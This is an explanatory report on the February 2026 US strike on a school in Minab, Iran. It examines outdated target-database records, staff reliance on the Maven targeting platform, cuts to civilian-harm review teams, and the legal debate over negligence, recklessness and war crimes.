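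No official has published a full explanation for the delay, but the risks that GAO listed in 2020 suggest several possible causes. MARS has to handle text, images, audio and intercepted signals, which do not fit into one data structure. It also has to exchange data with hundreds of older systems, some of which need changes first. The Joint Staff estimated that modernising three targeting systems to take full advantage of MARS would cost $155 million. The technology for automatic data entry was immature, and other agencies controlled some of the rules on sharing classified material.

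MARS could help catch records that wrongly list a civilian building as military. The DIA planned to include publicly available information, which the MIDB does not contain, so a school's website might appear beside the military record. Future users asked for a way to see how activity at a facility varies over time, to learn what is normal there. The DIA also wanted to let anyone in defence intelligence add or update records, but GAO could not establish how the agency would check all those edits promptly. Slow checks could delay a correct report that a barracks has become a school, and lax ones could let someone wrongly record a school as a barracks.

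### How an old label comes to look current

Suppose the platform displays the invented army compound whose corner building has become a clinic. The drone video is live and the satellite image is from last week, but the label beside them, "army barracks", comes from a record that nobody has checked for ten years. A viewer could easily assume the label is as recent as the imagery. The imagery may even seem to confirm the label, since the building has kept its old shape and still stands beside other army buildings.

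The date on a record can also mislead. A record may have one date for when somebody last established the building's function, another for its last edit and a third for its last transfer to the platform. If an analyst corrected the coordinates in January, the record may look current even though nobody has established the building's function for ten years. CSIS does not specify in its account which of these dates Maven users see.

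Copying makes the problem worse. The label passes from the database into a target list, then a briefing, and perhaps a language model's summary. An officer who finds "army barracks" in all four still has only one piece of evidence, because the other three were copied from the database. The database check in Belgrade was circular in the same way, and software can now make the copies in seconds.

The risk grows with the age of the last real check. If a share c of sites changes use each year, and nobody corrects the records, the probability that a label is wrong after t years is

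P(wrong) = 1 − (1 − c)^t

Nobody has published the value of c for military sites in Iran or anywhere else. The table applies two invented values of c to a list of 1,000 sites whose labels were all correct at the last check.

| Years since the last check | Wrong labels if 1% of sites change each year | Wrong labels if 3% change each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 49 | 141 |
| 10 | 96 | 263 |
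| 20 | 182 | 456 |

A list that starts out accurate can become dangerous without anyone making a new mistake, because buildings change use. Not every wrong label would hide a civilian building, since an army may turn a barracks into a depot.

Combining data could also expose such errors. One of the more than 150 inputs might show children at the gate or identify the building as a school. For that to help, the software must compare the input with the building's recorded function and alert someone if they conflict. If it only shows both on the same map, the comparison is left to a person who may have hundreds of other sites to review.

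Some Central Command staff thought the software was making that comparison. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told the Los Angeles Times that these staff expected Maven to flag outdated information and inconsistencies, but that it was unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users of such tools often come to expect things that are not in the contract.

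An expectation like that can lead to errors of omission. Suppose 96 of 1,000 labels are wrong, as in the table's third row. If the software caught 90 percent of them and raised no false alarms, only about 1 percent of the sites without an alert would have a wrong label. If it ran no checks, almost 10 percent would. A site without an alert looks the same on the screen in both cases, so staff need to know which checks the software has run.

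### The cuts to civilian-harm teams

The civilian-harm teams created after the Kabul strike could have checked the database independently. Their reviews had become routine, though they were never mandatory. Someone mapping local clinics and schools has much more reason to look for one inside an army compound than an analyst looking for naval bases does.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams before the war. People with direct knowledge told the Los Angeles Times that the Pentagon cut the staff of several teams by roughly 90 percent, leaving fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

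At ten minutes a site, ten people could look at 1,000 targets in about two working days, while one person would need more than four working weeks. Ten minutes is long enough to find a school on a public map, but not to study properly who uses a building.

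## 28 February 2026: the strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk missiles destroyed Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. The building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful armed force, and the US target database still listed it as military. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

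The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Outsiders can check the site's history on commercial satellite images, but nearly everything known about the American decision comes from unnamed officials, whose accounts differ on some points. Many news reports also repeat one another. At least six outlets carried the claim that commanders ignored warnings about old intelligence, but all of them took it from one CNN report with three unnamed sources.

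### The site from 2013 to 2026

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the naval base inside one compound. Local people say the building was a military facility during Iran's war with Iraq in the 1980s and later became a school. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) reports that a wall went up between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. The Los Angeles Times reports that the work was finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, assembly rows and play markings on the ground.

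The dates differ slightly because an image showing the wall establishes only that it was built after the previous image. When the missiles hit, the school had been physically separate from the base for about nine years according to the latest of these dates, or more than ten according to the Post's.

Analysts would have needed other evidence to know who was using the site in 2026, and that evidence was easy to find. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the site operated openly as a school. The school had a website and social media accounts, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

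A clinic in the same compound also changed. The Post dates the walls around it to 2022, and NPR dates them to between 2022 and 2024. A record last checked before 2015 would therefore have missed both buildings' apparent conversion to civilian use, and correcting the school's entry would not have corrected the clinic's.

It is less clear what the rest of the compound was used for. *Analysis Suggests School Was Hit Amid U.S. Strikes on Iranian Naval Base* (Browne and Boxerman, 2026) describes a motorist's video of two entrances with IRGC insignia and signs for a naval medical command. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress that the school stood on an active IRGC missile base, according to *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Minab's mayor says that the military left about 15 years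 ago. Even if Cooper is right, a school beside or inside an active base remains civilian unless someone uses it for military purposes, and no published evidence shows that anyone did.

The school's links to the IRGC do not change this either, because teaching the children of military personnel does not make a school a military site. The Post reported that the school might still be affiliated with the IRGC's navy. Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, said in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* that the school was for the children of navy personnel.

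### The database entry and the 2019 note

Nobody updated the official record, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that the site entered the war planning still classified as an IRGC facility. In March, one of the Post's sources had said that the US identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but not whether planners had mistaken the school for it. The later Los Angeles Times account probably deserves more weight, because it comes from people who took part in the investigation. The IRGC and factory labels could also both be correct, since a compound and a building inside it can have separate entries.

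In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded the change in a system that was not connected to the target database. This was the earliest known chance to prevent the strike. US rules require new vetting when a target's function has visibly changed, so a note in the target database should have led the intelligence agencies to review the site again.

It isn't clear how much the analyst had understood. According to The Decoder's headline, the note identified a school, while the Los Angeles Times mentions only remarks about modifications. A note reading "new wall and gate" would have been much easier to overlook than one reading "this is now a school". The note's existence is fairly well supported, though the sources are unnamed. CNN's sources separately described a surveillance tool that had detected changes that never reached the database, and this may be the same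 episode.

It is also not publicly known who should have corrected the entry. The Post reports that every numbered site in the database has an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process thought that responsibility for this one lay with either Central Command's own intelligence staff or the DIA. The DIA has many analysts working inside the command, and the same person said the number of targets could have overwhelmed them.

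The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays, via Bloomberg, a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. That age is puzzling because the wall, the entrances, the pitch and the markings had already appeared in commercial images by early 2019, seven years before the strike.

The image may have been older than the reports suggest, in which case a newer one would have helped, or too coarse to show the markings, in which case the command needed a sharper one. The school's features may also have been visible but nobody recognised them, which would explain why officials later said the picture "did not show" a school. In that case, the command needed somebody to check the picture for signs that the building was civilian.

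If the 90-day limit on the age of imagery used for damage estimates still applied, planners had a recent image as well as the old one, had a waiver, or broke the rule. There is no published account of which happened.

The written intelligence was apparently even older. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites a CNN report that much of the information behind the war's opening targets, including the data on the IRGC site beside the school, was more than ten years old. The two ages are compatible, because planners could have had a description written before the wall went up and a photograph taken after it.

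### How the school became a first-day target

The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said that in the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air attack, and that this order left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The IRGC's naval division, which can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, was high on Central Command's list.

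Staff loaded the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and the site was one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials did not explain how much of the recommendation came from Maven's ranking and how much from the staff using it.

The site had probably been on a US target list for years. The United States had been preparing targets for a possible war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the school building hadn't already been on a list. Another person said planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, but this person did not know whether the school was among them. Many locations came from Israeli intelligence, but two Israeli officials said nobody had discussed this target with their army.

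Central Command then produced the coordinates for the strike from outdated DIA information, according to two people briefed on the preliminary findings and quoted in CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on satellite images at Middlebury College, told NPR that the attack had very precisely hit almost every building in the compound. Satellite images taken after the strike suggest that planners may have treated the whole compound as one military site and assigned an aimpoint to each roof, including the school's, without asking what each building was for.

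### The checks before launch

Five further checks might have caught the old label, and the evidence about them is of very uneven quality.

CNN's three sources said the target-development system contained alerts that old intelligence needed rechecking. Common Dreams also describes messages to senior officers. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* traces the old intelligence to the target database and its unfinished replacement. Harici, a Turkish news site, reports that only a senior officer could approve adding a target to a strike list. Commanders set the warnings aside for "expediency", and two of CNN's sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

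An alert that a record is old doesn't show that a barracks has become a school, but it can prompt an analyst to check. Checking a recent image or a business directory could have been enough to identify the school. The claim is serious but thinly sourced. US officials neither confirmed nor denied it, and the published versions report that some Iranian records carried warnings but don't quote the one for Minab.

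CNN's report also seems to conflict with the Los Angeles Times account, in which some Central Command staff trusted Maven to flag stale information. If CNN is right, other systems had already flagged it. Both accounts can be true if the warnings stayed in the databases and never appeared in Maven, or if commanders saw them and the staff using Maven did not. The difference affects who was at fault, because commanders may have chosen to dismiss a warning, or staff may have misunderstood their software and waited for a warning it was never built to give.

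According to Aydogan's summary of CNN's report, analysts updated some records before the war, starting with mobile and more threatening sites, and left fixed sites like this one largely unverified. The site was apparently a low priority for checking, yet it was attacked on the first day. Checking mobile sites first makes sense for avoiding missed targets, since a missile launcher may have moved while a barracks will still be there. The order makes much less sense for avoiding civilian harm, because a building's use can change over ten years even if its location doesn't.

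Fresh vetting could have revealed the 2019 remark. It would have given an agency that held the remark a chance to object, though the agency might instead have abstained or confirmed the old entry. A commander may skip vetting, and it is not publicly known whether it took place. Three people familiar with the process told the Post only that older targets "may not" have received it, given the speed and scale of the operation.

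Albergotti's sources, former officials, would expect another review 24 to 48 hours before launch. The evidence for this step is the weakest, because they were describing normal practice and did not know whether the review had happened in this case. They also did not know whether any reviewer had asked for a computer comparison of old and new images. A reviewer with only one recent image could not have seen that the wall was new. The pitch and the playground markings would have been visible in that image if it was sharp enough, but the reviewer would still have had to ask why a naval facility had them.

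Military lawyers also review such lists. According to Albergotti, they would have had the site removed if anyone had identified it as a school, but their file listed it as military. The Post could not establish who gave the final approval, which normally comes from a commander of three-star rank or higher.

Officials involved in the investigation said outright that no member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site. They blamed staff cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. Even a larger team would have found nothing if planners hadn't shown it the target list. The team normally mapped schools and clinics, so its review would probably have been the check most likely to find a school with its own website. Still, the Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether a review would have raised enough doubt.

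Human Rights Watch (2026) lists several precautions that US forces had adopted in recent years, including using multiple intelligence sources and advisers on the civilian environment. Using several sources would have made little difference in Minab if they all contained the same outdated entry.

### The morning of the strike

28 February was a Saturday, the first day of the Iranian working week, and the children were in class. The bombing of Iran began at about 9:45 local time. When news of it reached Minab, the school decided to close, and teachers started phoning parents.

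Abdollah Karyanipak, who worked in a municipal office, told the Post that he got his call at about 11:10 and reached the school ten minutes later. He was waiting at the front door for his sons, aged seven and eight, when the first missile hit. The blast threw him backwards, and when he got up the entrance had collapsed. Both boys died.

The provincial governor put the attack at about 10:45. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths in London that reconstructed the attack with Sky News, put the first explosions at about 11:22. The later time is more likely, because it fits Karyanipak's account and because Browne and Boxerman found the first social media posts shortly after 11:30. A satellite image from roughly 10:30 shows no damage, which fits either time. Forensic Architecture counted nine strikes on the area in a minute and a half and found that the school was the fourth building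 hit.

The missile was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships and submarines at targets hundreds of miles away. The crew that launches it works from coordinates and does not see the building. The Post reports that eight munitions experts recognised a Tomahawk in a video of a strike on a building near the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. Browne and Boxerman had no visible weapon fragments to examine in early March. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts later identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk.

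Accounts disagree about how many missiles hit the school itself, but two is the best-supported number. The Los Angeles Times reports that two struck the building and its grounds. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three hit the compound in rapid succession. Karyanipak heard three or four large explosions, the later ones five or ten seconds after the first. These accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because other missiles were hitting the buildings next door and someone who has just been knocked over by a blast can't tell which building each one hit.

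Accounts differ on how much time passed between the strikes. A photo caption that Fox News published mentions two strikes about 40 minutes apart. Two Red Crescent medics and a victim's father told Middle East Eye, a news site, that the principal had moved surviving pupils to a prayer room before a second missile hit it, which would have taken at least a few minutes. Karyanipak's account leaves no time for this. The governor's time and the later one are also almost 40 minutes apart, so the caption may have mistaken two reported times for a single attack for two strikes. The interval matters because, if it was about 40 minutes, the command had a chance to learn of its mistake and stop the second missile.

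The attack damaged at least half a dozen other buildings, including the clinic. Three independent experts confirmed NPR's reading that the points of impact look like deliberate, accurate hits, which makes a stray missile a poor explanation. The school was a misidentified target. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible.

### How many people died

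No outside investigator could reach the school in the first days, and the early totals came from Iranian officials and state media. Later counts are somewhat lower. Several reports still used a higher official figure in July, including The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Its total in the table is the sum of the children and teachers it lists.

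| Count | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials and state media, in Browne and Boxerman | At least 175 | "Many" |
| Iranian state media, in NPR | 165 | "Many" |
| Iranian state media, in The New Arab | 182 | 168 |
| Just Security | At least 165 | Not given separately |
| Amnesty International, in Straight Arrow News | 156 | 120 |
| Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |

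The number 168 may have caused some of the confusion. Fox News gives it as the lowest total that Iran claimed, while The New Arab gives it as the number of children alone and counts 14 teachers separately. Someone may have added the teachers to a total that already included them.

Amnesty's count looks more reliable because it comes with a detailed breakdown. The 156 dead on a published list are 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic worker and an unborn child. The gap between 120 and 123 children matches the three pupils whose remains searchers never found, although neither source explains the difference. Identification was slow. In July, Iranian officials said they had recovered another 62 body fragments, which DNA tests matched to 32 pupils.

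Zand told Fox News in March that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed any figure, which was a fair objection at the time. She also asked what 65 boys would have been doing in a girls' school. The school taught boys and girls on separate floors, and Karyanipak's sons were among the pupils.

Estimates of the number of pupils present range from 170 to 264, according to Just Security. If 120 of them died, the attack killed between 45 and 71 percent of the pupils present.

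### One target every 86 seconds

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The rate is easy to calculate:

86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 targets ≈ 86 seconds per target

It is tempting to conclude that somebody had 86 seconds to decide whether the school was a barracks. But the figure is the average interval between attacks, and it says nothing about how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Many people can review targets at the same time, and they can start weeks before the first launch. The average time available for each target depends on how many people do the work and for how long:

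time per target = reviewers × hours each ÷ number of targets

The table uses invented staffing levels for a list of 1,000 targets. The interval between attacks is 86 seconds in every row.

| Reviewers | Hours each | Average time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 3 minutes |
| 50 | 10 | 30 minutes |
| 50 | 100 | 5 hours |

Nobody has published the actual numbers for Iran, or how long anyone looked at the Minab file. When officials mentioned "several minutes" for work in Maven, they meant the time spent preparing target lists, not checking buildings.

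First-day targets should in principle be the best-checked of a war, because planners can work on them before it starts. The school's location had been fixed throughout. By 11 March the US had hit 5,500 targets, according to the Post, which implies roughly 400 to 450 a day after the opening day. Staff had to find or approve some of those later targets during the fighting.

The size of the opening attack could still have contributed to the mistake. A longer list takes more checking, and the officials said that the order for a large assault left less time to finish it. A commander who lacked the staff to check 1,000 sites by the deadline for the whole list could have attacked fewer on the first day, starting with recently verified ones.

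### Maven's part in the decision

In the essay *Kill Chain*, artificialbureaucracy complains that within days of the strike, much of the public argument was about whether Claude, the language model inside Maven, had selected the school. Published reporting does not show that Claude or any other software chose the school by itself. The site's military label came from a record that people had made and failed to correct. Staff loaded the record into Maven, and officers had to approve the attack.

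Software may still have influenced the choice. Two people familiar with the platform told the Post that combining Maven and Claude had sped up the campaign. The newspaper also reports that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. If Maven ranked the Minab compound highly, it helped put an unchecked site in the first day's attack. Nobody has published the ranking, so it's impossible to say whether planners would have chosen the same compound from a paper list, though they might well have, given the priority they gave to the IRGC's navy.

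The officials involved in the investigation said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. If staff skipped checks because they expected Maven to warn them, that was automation bias leading to an error of omission. But the officials gave no example of anyone skipping a specific check for this reason, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

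Albergotti's sources blame the people who collect intelligence and study satellite images. He adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. He is probably right that an automated web search could have found the school, given its public listings. It is less certain that image software would have recognised it, since the wall and the playground were already there in every recent picture. In either case, someone would have had to use the software to check the building, and there is no public sign that anyone did.

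### Drone coverage

The main published accounts mention no drone video of the school from the weeks before the attack or from the attack itself. Reporters reconstructed the site's history from satellite images, and the attack from satellite images, phone videos and witnesses. The reports don't specify what kind of sensor supplied the "surveillance tool" that CNN's sources mentioned. It might have been a drone, but satellites could have recorded all the changes described.

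Secret footage of the school may exist, since Maven takes in drone video and US forces were watching the region closely before the war, but Iran's air defences would have made it risky to fly a drone over Minab. Video from any school morning that winter would have shown children arriving at a gate that opened onto the street. If the command had no video, the planners depended on satellite images and the database to identify the building, although people in Minab could have identified it by telephone.

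## March–December 2026: the dispute over cause and law

Published accounts of the Minab strike mostly agree that the school's official record was out of date. They disagree about why nobody noticed before the launch, and about who is legally responsible.

The US government has said little about either question. In its first statement, Central Command said it was looking into reports of civilian harm (Bosch, *Does international law still matter?*, 2026). The Trump administration initially blamed Iran without offering evidence, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). In May, Admiral Cooper told Congress that the Pentagon's own inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). Yet in late November, ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después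 del ataque* (2026) reported that Washington had still not acknowledged carrying out the attack.

### Old records

The people who spoke to Albergotti in March, including former military officials, blame the thousands of staff who gather intelligence and study satellite pictures to build US target lists. They say AI mostly helps the military identify unknown or moving targets. The Minab compound was a fixed site that analysts had identified long before, so the military didn't need software to find it. Somebody missed the new wall and entrance, or failed to add a publicly listed school to the database.

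Albergotti adds that software could have caught the mistake by comparing old and new images or running an ordinary web search.

If this explanation is right, the wrong label should predate the war planning, and old target lists should contain similar errors regardless of the software used. The evidence fits both predictions. An analyst had noted changes at the site by 2019, and outdated records had caused problems in Belgrade and Syria before Maven existed. In July an official told CNN that investigators needed more time because the mistakes went back years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

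Old records explain the wrong label well, but not why nobody caught it during later checks. The claim that AI would have found the school also holds only if someone would have used it to check. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, warned Albergotti that people could come to rely too heavily on machines and cut short their own review.

Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. He accepts that automation also allows more strikes. If software halved the error rate but tripled the number of strikes, mistaken strikes would rise by 50%.

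### Trust in Maven

A second explanation focuses on why staff didn't check and correct the record before the attack. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carried a Bloomberg report that investigators had identified flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI as contributing factors. Bloomberg may have relied on some of the same officials as the Los Angeles Times, so its report may not be independent confirmation.

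The software could have contributed to the error without choosing the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* suggested in March that a system like Maven might have given an old database code "a false aura of analytical confidence".

Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it was not responsible for the data or for finding errors in it. If that is right, the company broke no promise, but staff may still have relied on a check that did not exist.

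Marta Bo of the Asser Institute, by contrast, says that planners using platforms of this kind can choose which datasets to use, and that the systems can flag the age of data and prompt further checks. If Maven had such a function, the staff's expectation was reasonable and somebody may have failed to set it up properly. Bo gives no source for this claim, and Palantir's reply suggests that the company did not consider such checks its job. Bo and Palantir could both be right if Maven displayed a record's date but left people to decide whether it was too old.

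If this explanation is right, the platform's logs and interviews with staff should show that sites without an alert were checked less than they would have been on the older systems. Nobody has published such evidence. Early reports that AI was unlikely to have caused the error do not rule out this explanation, because they mostly addressed whether software had picked the target. Cooper's statement, quoted by Chatham House, that humans will always make the final decisions does not rule it out either, because automation bias is a mistake made by the human who decides.

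### Haste and staff cuts

A third explanation is that the fault lies with the leaders who decided the size and timing of the opening attack and how many people would check the targets. This fits the order for an overwhelming attack, the reduced civilian-harm team and the warnings that commanders reportedly set aside.

These choices could also explain why staff relied on Maven. Cooper said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and a command that values this speed may give its staff little reason to check a record's history. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* said that reliance on outdated information, or less oversight of strikes, would suggest a breakdown in safeguards that US forces had developed over recent years.

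If haste was the main cause, mistakes should be more common among targets that staff added or approved late, and less common in campaigns with more reviewers. Bloomberg mentions a series of civilian-casualty incidents after Minab, and more than 70 Democratic lawmakers complained to Hegseth in October of a "continued pattern". These accounts fit the explanation only loosely. Nobody can tell whether the error rate rose without knowing the number of strikes and the results of each review.

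The main evidence that haste was not the only cause is that the entry stayed wrong for years when there was no deadline, including after 2022, when the Pentagon was building up its civilian-harm teams. But those teams normally worked on planned strikes, and there is no report that one looked at Minab before the cuts.

### How the explanations fit together

An invented example shows why the outcome of a strike can't settle this argument. Suppose a target list contains 20 civilian buildings with military labels, and a careful review catches 90 percent of such errors. If staff review every site, two of the buildings remain on the list. If they review only half the list, 11 remain:

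20 − (0.9 × 10) = 11

The result is the same whether staff skipped half the sites because they trusted software or ran out of time. Better records would also have helped. If only two labels had been wrong at the start, reviewing half the list would have left about one wrong label.

All three causes could therefore have been necessary in Minab. An accurate record would have kept the school off the list. A reviewer who did not expect Maven to find the error might also have kept it off, as might a civilian-harm team with enough staff and access to the plan. The explanations conflict mainly over what people knew. If commanders saw and dismissed a warning about this record, misplaced trust in Maven matters much less.

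### Honest mistake, carelessness or recklessness

A state can break the law of war without any of its officials committing a crime. Whether the United States broke that law depends on what its forces attacked and how well they checked it. A criminal case would also require proof of an individual's state of mind.

The best defence is that the planners made an honest mistake. The Law of War Manual, as quoted by Lawfare, a US website on national security law, refers to available information "evaluated in good faith". The official record listed the site as a naval facility, so a planner with no reason to question it could claim to have met this standard. A defender could also use the Belgrade committee's argument about rare failures, since US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the day they hit the school.

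Just Security replies that the belief also has to be reasonable. A sincere but negligent belief does not make an attack on a school lawful, and failing to do everything feasible to verify the target is a separate violation. The article says the US could gather information freely in Minab. That overstates what drones could do, given Iran's air defences, but the US could read the school's website or obtain a recent satellite picture without flying over the town.

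Bosch wrote in the first week that too few facts had been verified for a firm legal conclusion. Later reporting has made the case for a violation much stronger. Human Rights Watch said within days of the first reported inquiry findings that the attack could not be called a "blameless mistake". Amnesty International argued in *USA/Iran* that attacking without recognising the school would indicate gross negligence. If US forces did know about it, Amnesty said, they should have taken precautions such as striking at night, and failing to do so would have been reckless.

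On the public evidence, the United States probably failed in its duty to verify the target. The target was a fixed site, the signs of a school were easy to find, and the planners had years to look for them. The published facts are much weaker evidence of a crime.

Lawyers disagree about what state of mind a war crime requires. Just Security applies the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, under which the attacker must act with intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence is not enough. Human Rights Watch also includes reckless attacks, in which the attacker knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. The Yugoslavia tribunal took a similar view in 2003, when it convicted a Bosnian Serb general, Stanislav Galić, over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo.

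Bo argues that a very serious failure to verify can itself be evidence of intent or recklessness. She thinks the violation in Minab was so apparent and the result so foreseeable that the planners would find it hard to deny having at least accepted the risk. But the fact that a careful planner would have foreseen the result does not prove that these planners did. If they never questioned the label, they did not knowingly accept a risk to children.

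The warnings that CNN reported in July could strengthen Bo's case. Just Security wrote in March that senior commanders were unlikely to face criminal responsibility unless somebody had specifically warned them that the building was misclassified. A warning that a record is old is less specific, but it alerts a commander to the possibility that the building's use has changed.

How serious that risk was depends on whether one considers a single target or the whole list. Suppose one in 100 old records hides a civilian building. A commander who approves one such target takes a 1 percent risk of attacking civilians by mistake. If the commander approves 300, and the errors are independent, the chance of including at least one civilian building is

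1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent

A prosecutor would normally have to show recklessness about the attack on the school itself. But a commander who dismissed warnings for hundreds of records at once could hardly claim that a mistake among them was unforeseeable.

The table summarises how the consequences change with the attackers' state of mind. The first row follows the American good-faith standard.

| State of mind | Has the US broken the law of war? | Has an individual committed a crime? |
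|---|---|---|
| Reasonable belief after proper checks | No | No |
| Careless belief that the school was military | Yes | Probably not a war crime, but possibly an offence under US military law |
| Awareness of a serious risk, ignored | Yes | A war crime on the broader view; doubtful under the Rome Statute |
| Knowledge that it was a working civilian school | Yes | A war crime |

Just Security considers dereliction of duty under US military law the most realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew of it or should have known, and wilfully or negligently failed to carry it out. They would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. But military law would not normally cover a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, and it isn't publicly known who was responsible for the Minab entry.

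A military that uses software still has the duty to verify its targets. Völkerrechtsblog argues that a military using a decision-support system must also take precautions to ensure the system is accurate and reliable. On that view, relying on Maven to find stale records without first establishing that it could do so would be a failure to take precautions, even if the software worked as its makers intended.

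### The UN mission's findings

In September, the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran issued the fullest outside legal finding so far. The mission, a panel of three experts that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission cannot convict anyone. Its report also accuses the Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity in their crackdown on protesters, which suggests that the mission is not biased toward Tehran.

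The mission based its attribution partly on the missile, since the United States is the only party to the war with Tomahawks. According to MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*, the mission also cited media reports of the preliminary US inquiry. The missile is better evidence than those reports, which depend on unnamed American officials. Cooper's statement in May also supports the attribution.

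The experts concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", and cited survivors who said it was struck twice. This conclusion agrees with earlier expert readings of the impact points, including the one in Human Rights Watch's *US/Israel* (2026). Researchers for that report reviewed about 40 satellite images from the past 25 years and others taken after the attack. Amnesty counted direct hits on 12 structures besides the school. The accuracy of the hits does not show what the planners thought the building was.

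The mission also found that the school was clearly identifiable and that nothing indicated military use. It classified the attack as the crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack resulting in loss of life or injury to civilians", not as a deliberate attack on civilians.

Under the law of war, indiscriminate attacks include those not directed at a specific military objective, so even a very accurate missile can be used indiscriminately. The mission could therefore find a war crime without finding that the attackers knew children were inside. An American lawyer could reply that the planners aimed at what they believed was a specific military objective, and that the mission was treating a factual error as an indiscriminate attack.

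The finding means the mission saw more than carelessness, because negligence alone is not normally a war crime. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) emphasises how easy the school was to identify, but does not explain why the mission concluded that somebody knowingly took a risk rather than made an avoidable mistake. One possible reason, following Bo's argument, is that the failure to check was serious enough to be evidence of recklessness. The inference from negligence to recklessness remains the part of the finding most open to challenge while the attackers' records are secret.

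The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev. The US made no immediate comment when the findings came out, though Hegseth had earlier said that it would "never target civilian targets". That statement denies an intention to hit civilians, which a reckless attack does not require. The Human Rights Council debated the report on 21 September (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026).

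### The sports complex in Lamerd

The mission made the same finding about a second attack that day, on a sports complex and residential area in the southern town of Lamerd. It found that missiles had scattered tungsten pellets over the area. MyJoyOnline, citing local authorities, reports that at least 21 civilians were killed, including seven children, while Global Issues puts the number at 22.

The United States says that it carried out no strikes on Lamerd that day. It also disputes reports that the weapon was a Precision Strike Missile, a ground-launched missile that no other party to the war has. The mission relied on that identification to attribute the strike to the United States. If the identification is right, the American denial is very hard to accept, but much of the case against the United States depends on it. The attribution is therefore less secure than the one for Minab, where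 an American admiral has linked the strike to a US missile.

The mission again found that the site was clearly identifiable and that no information indicated military use. But the published accounts do not say why the complex was hit or whether it was on a target list. An old database entry would support the first explanation for Minab, and a target added at the last minute would support the third. The attackers might also have been aiming at something else nearby, since pellets spread over a wide area and can kill people well away from the aimpoint.

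### Claims for compensation

A government that violates the law of war owes reparation even if no court convicts anyone. The UN mission called for full compensation to the victims. A Tehran court held the first hearing in relatives' civil case for compensation against the United States on 24 November, according to ABC Color. *Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School Attack*, published by the Hezbollah-linked outlet Al-Ahed News, quotes an Iranian vice-president as saying that Tehran has begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries. He said some of these cases were still awaiting registration.

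Even with strong evidence, the claimants face a serious obstacle because states usually have immunity in foreign courts for the acts of their armed forces. The International Court of Justice upheld this principle in 2012 in a dispute between Germany and Italy over Nazi crimes. American law also excludes most claims over US forces' combat activities in wartime. An Iranian court may award damages, but the families would probably struggle to collect them.

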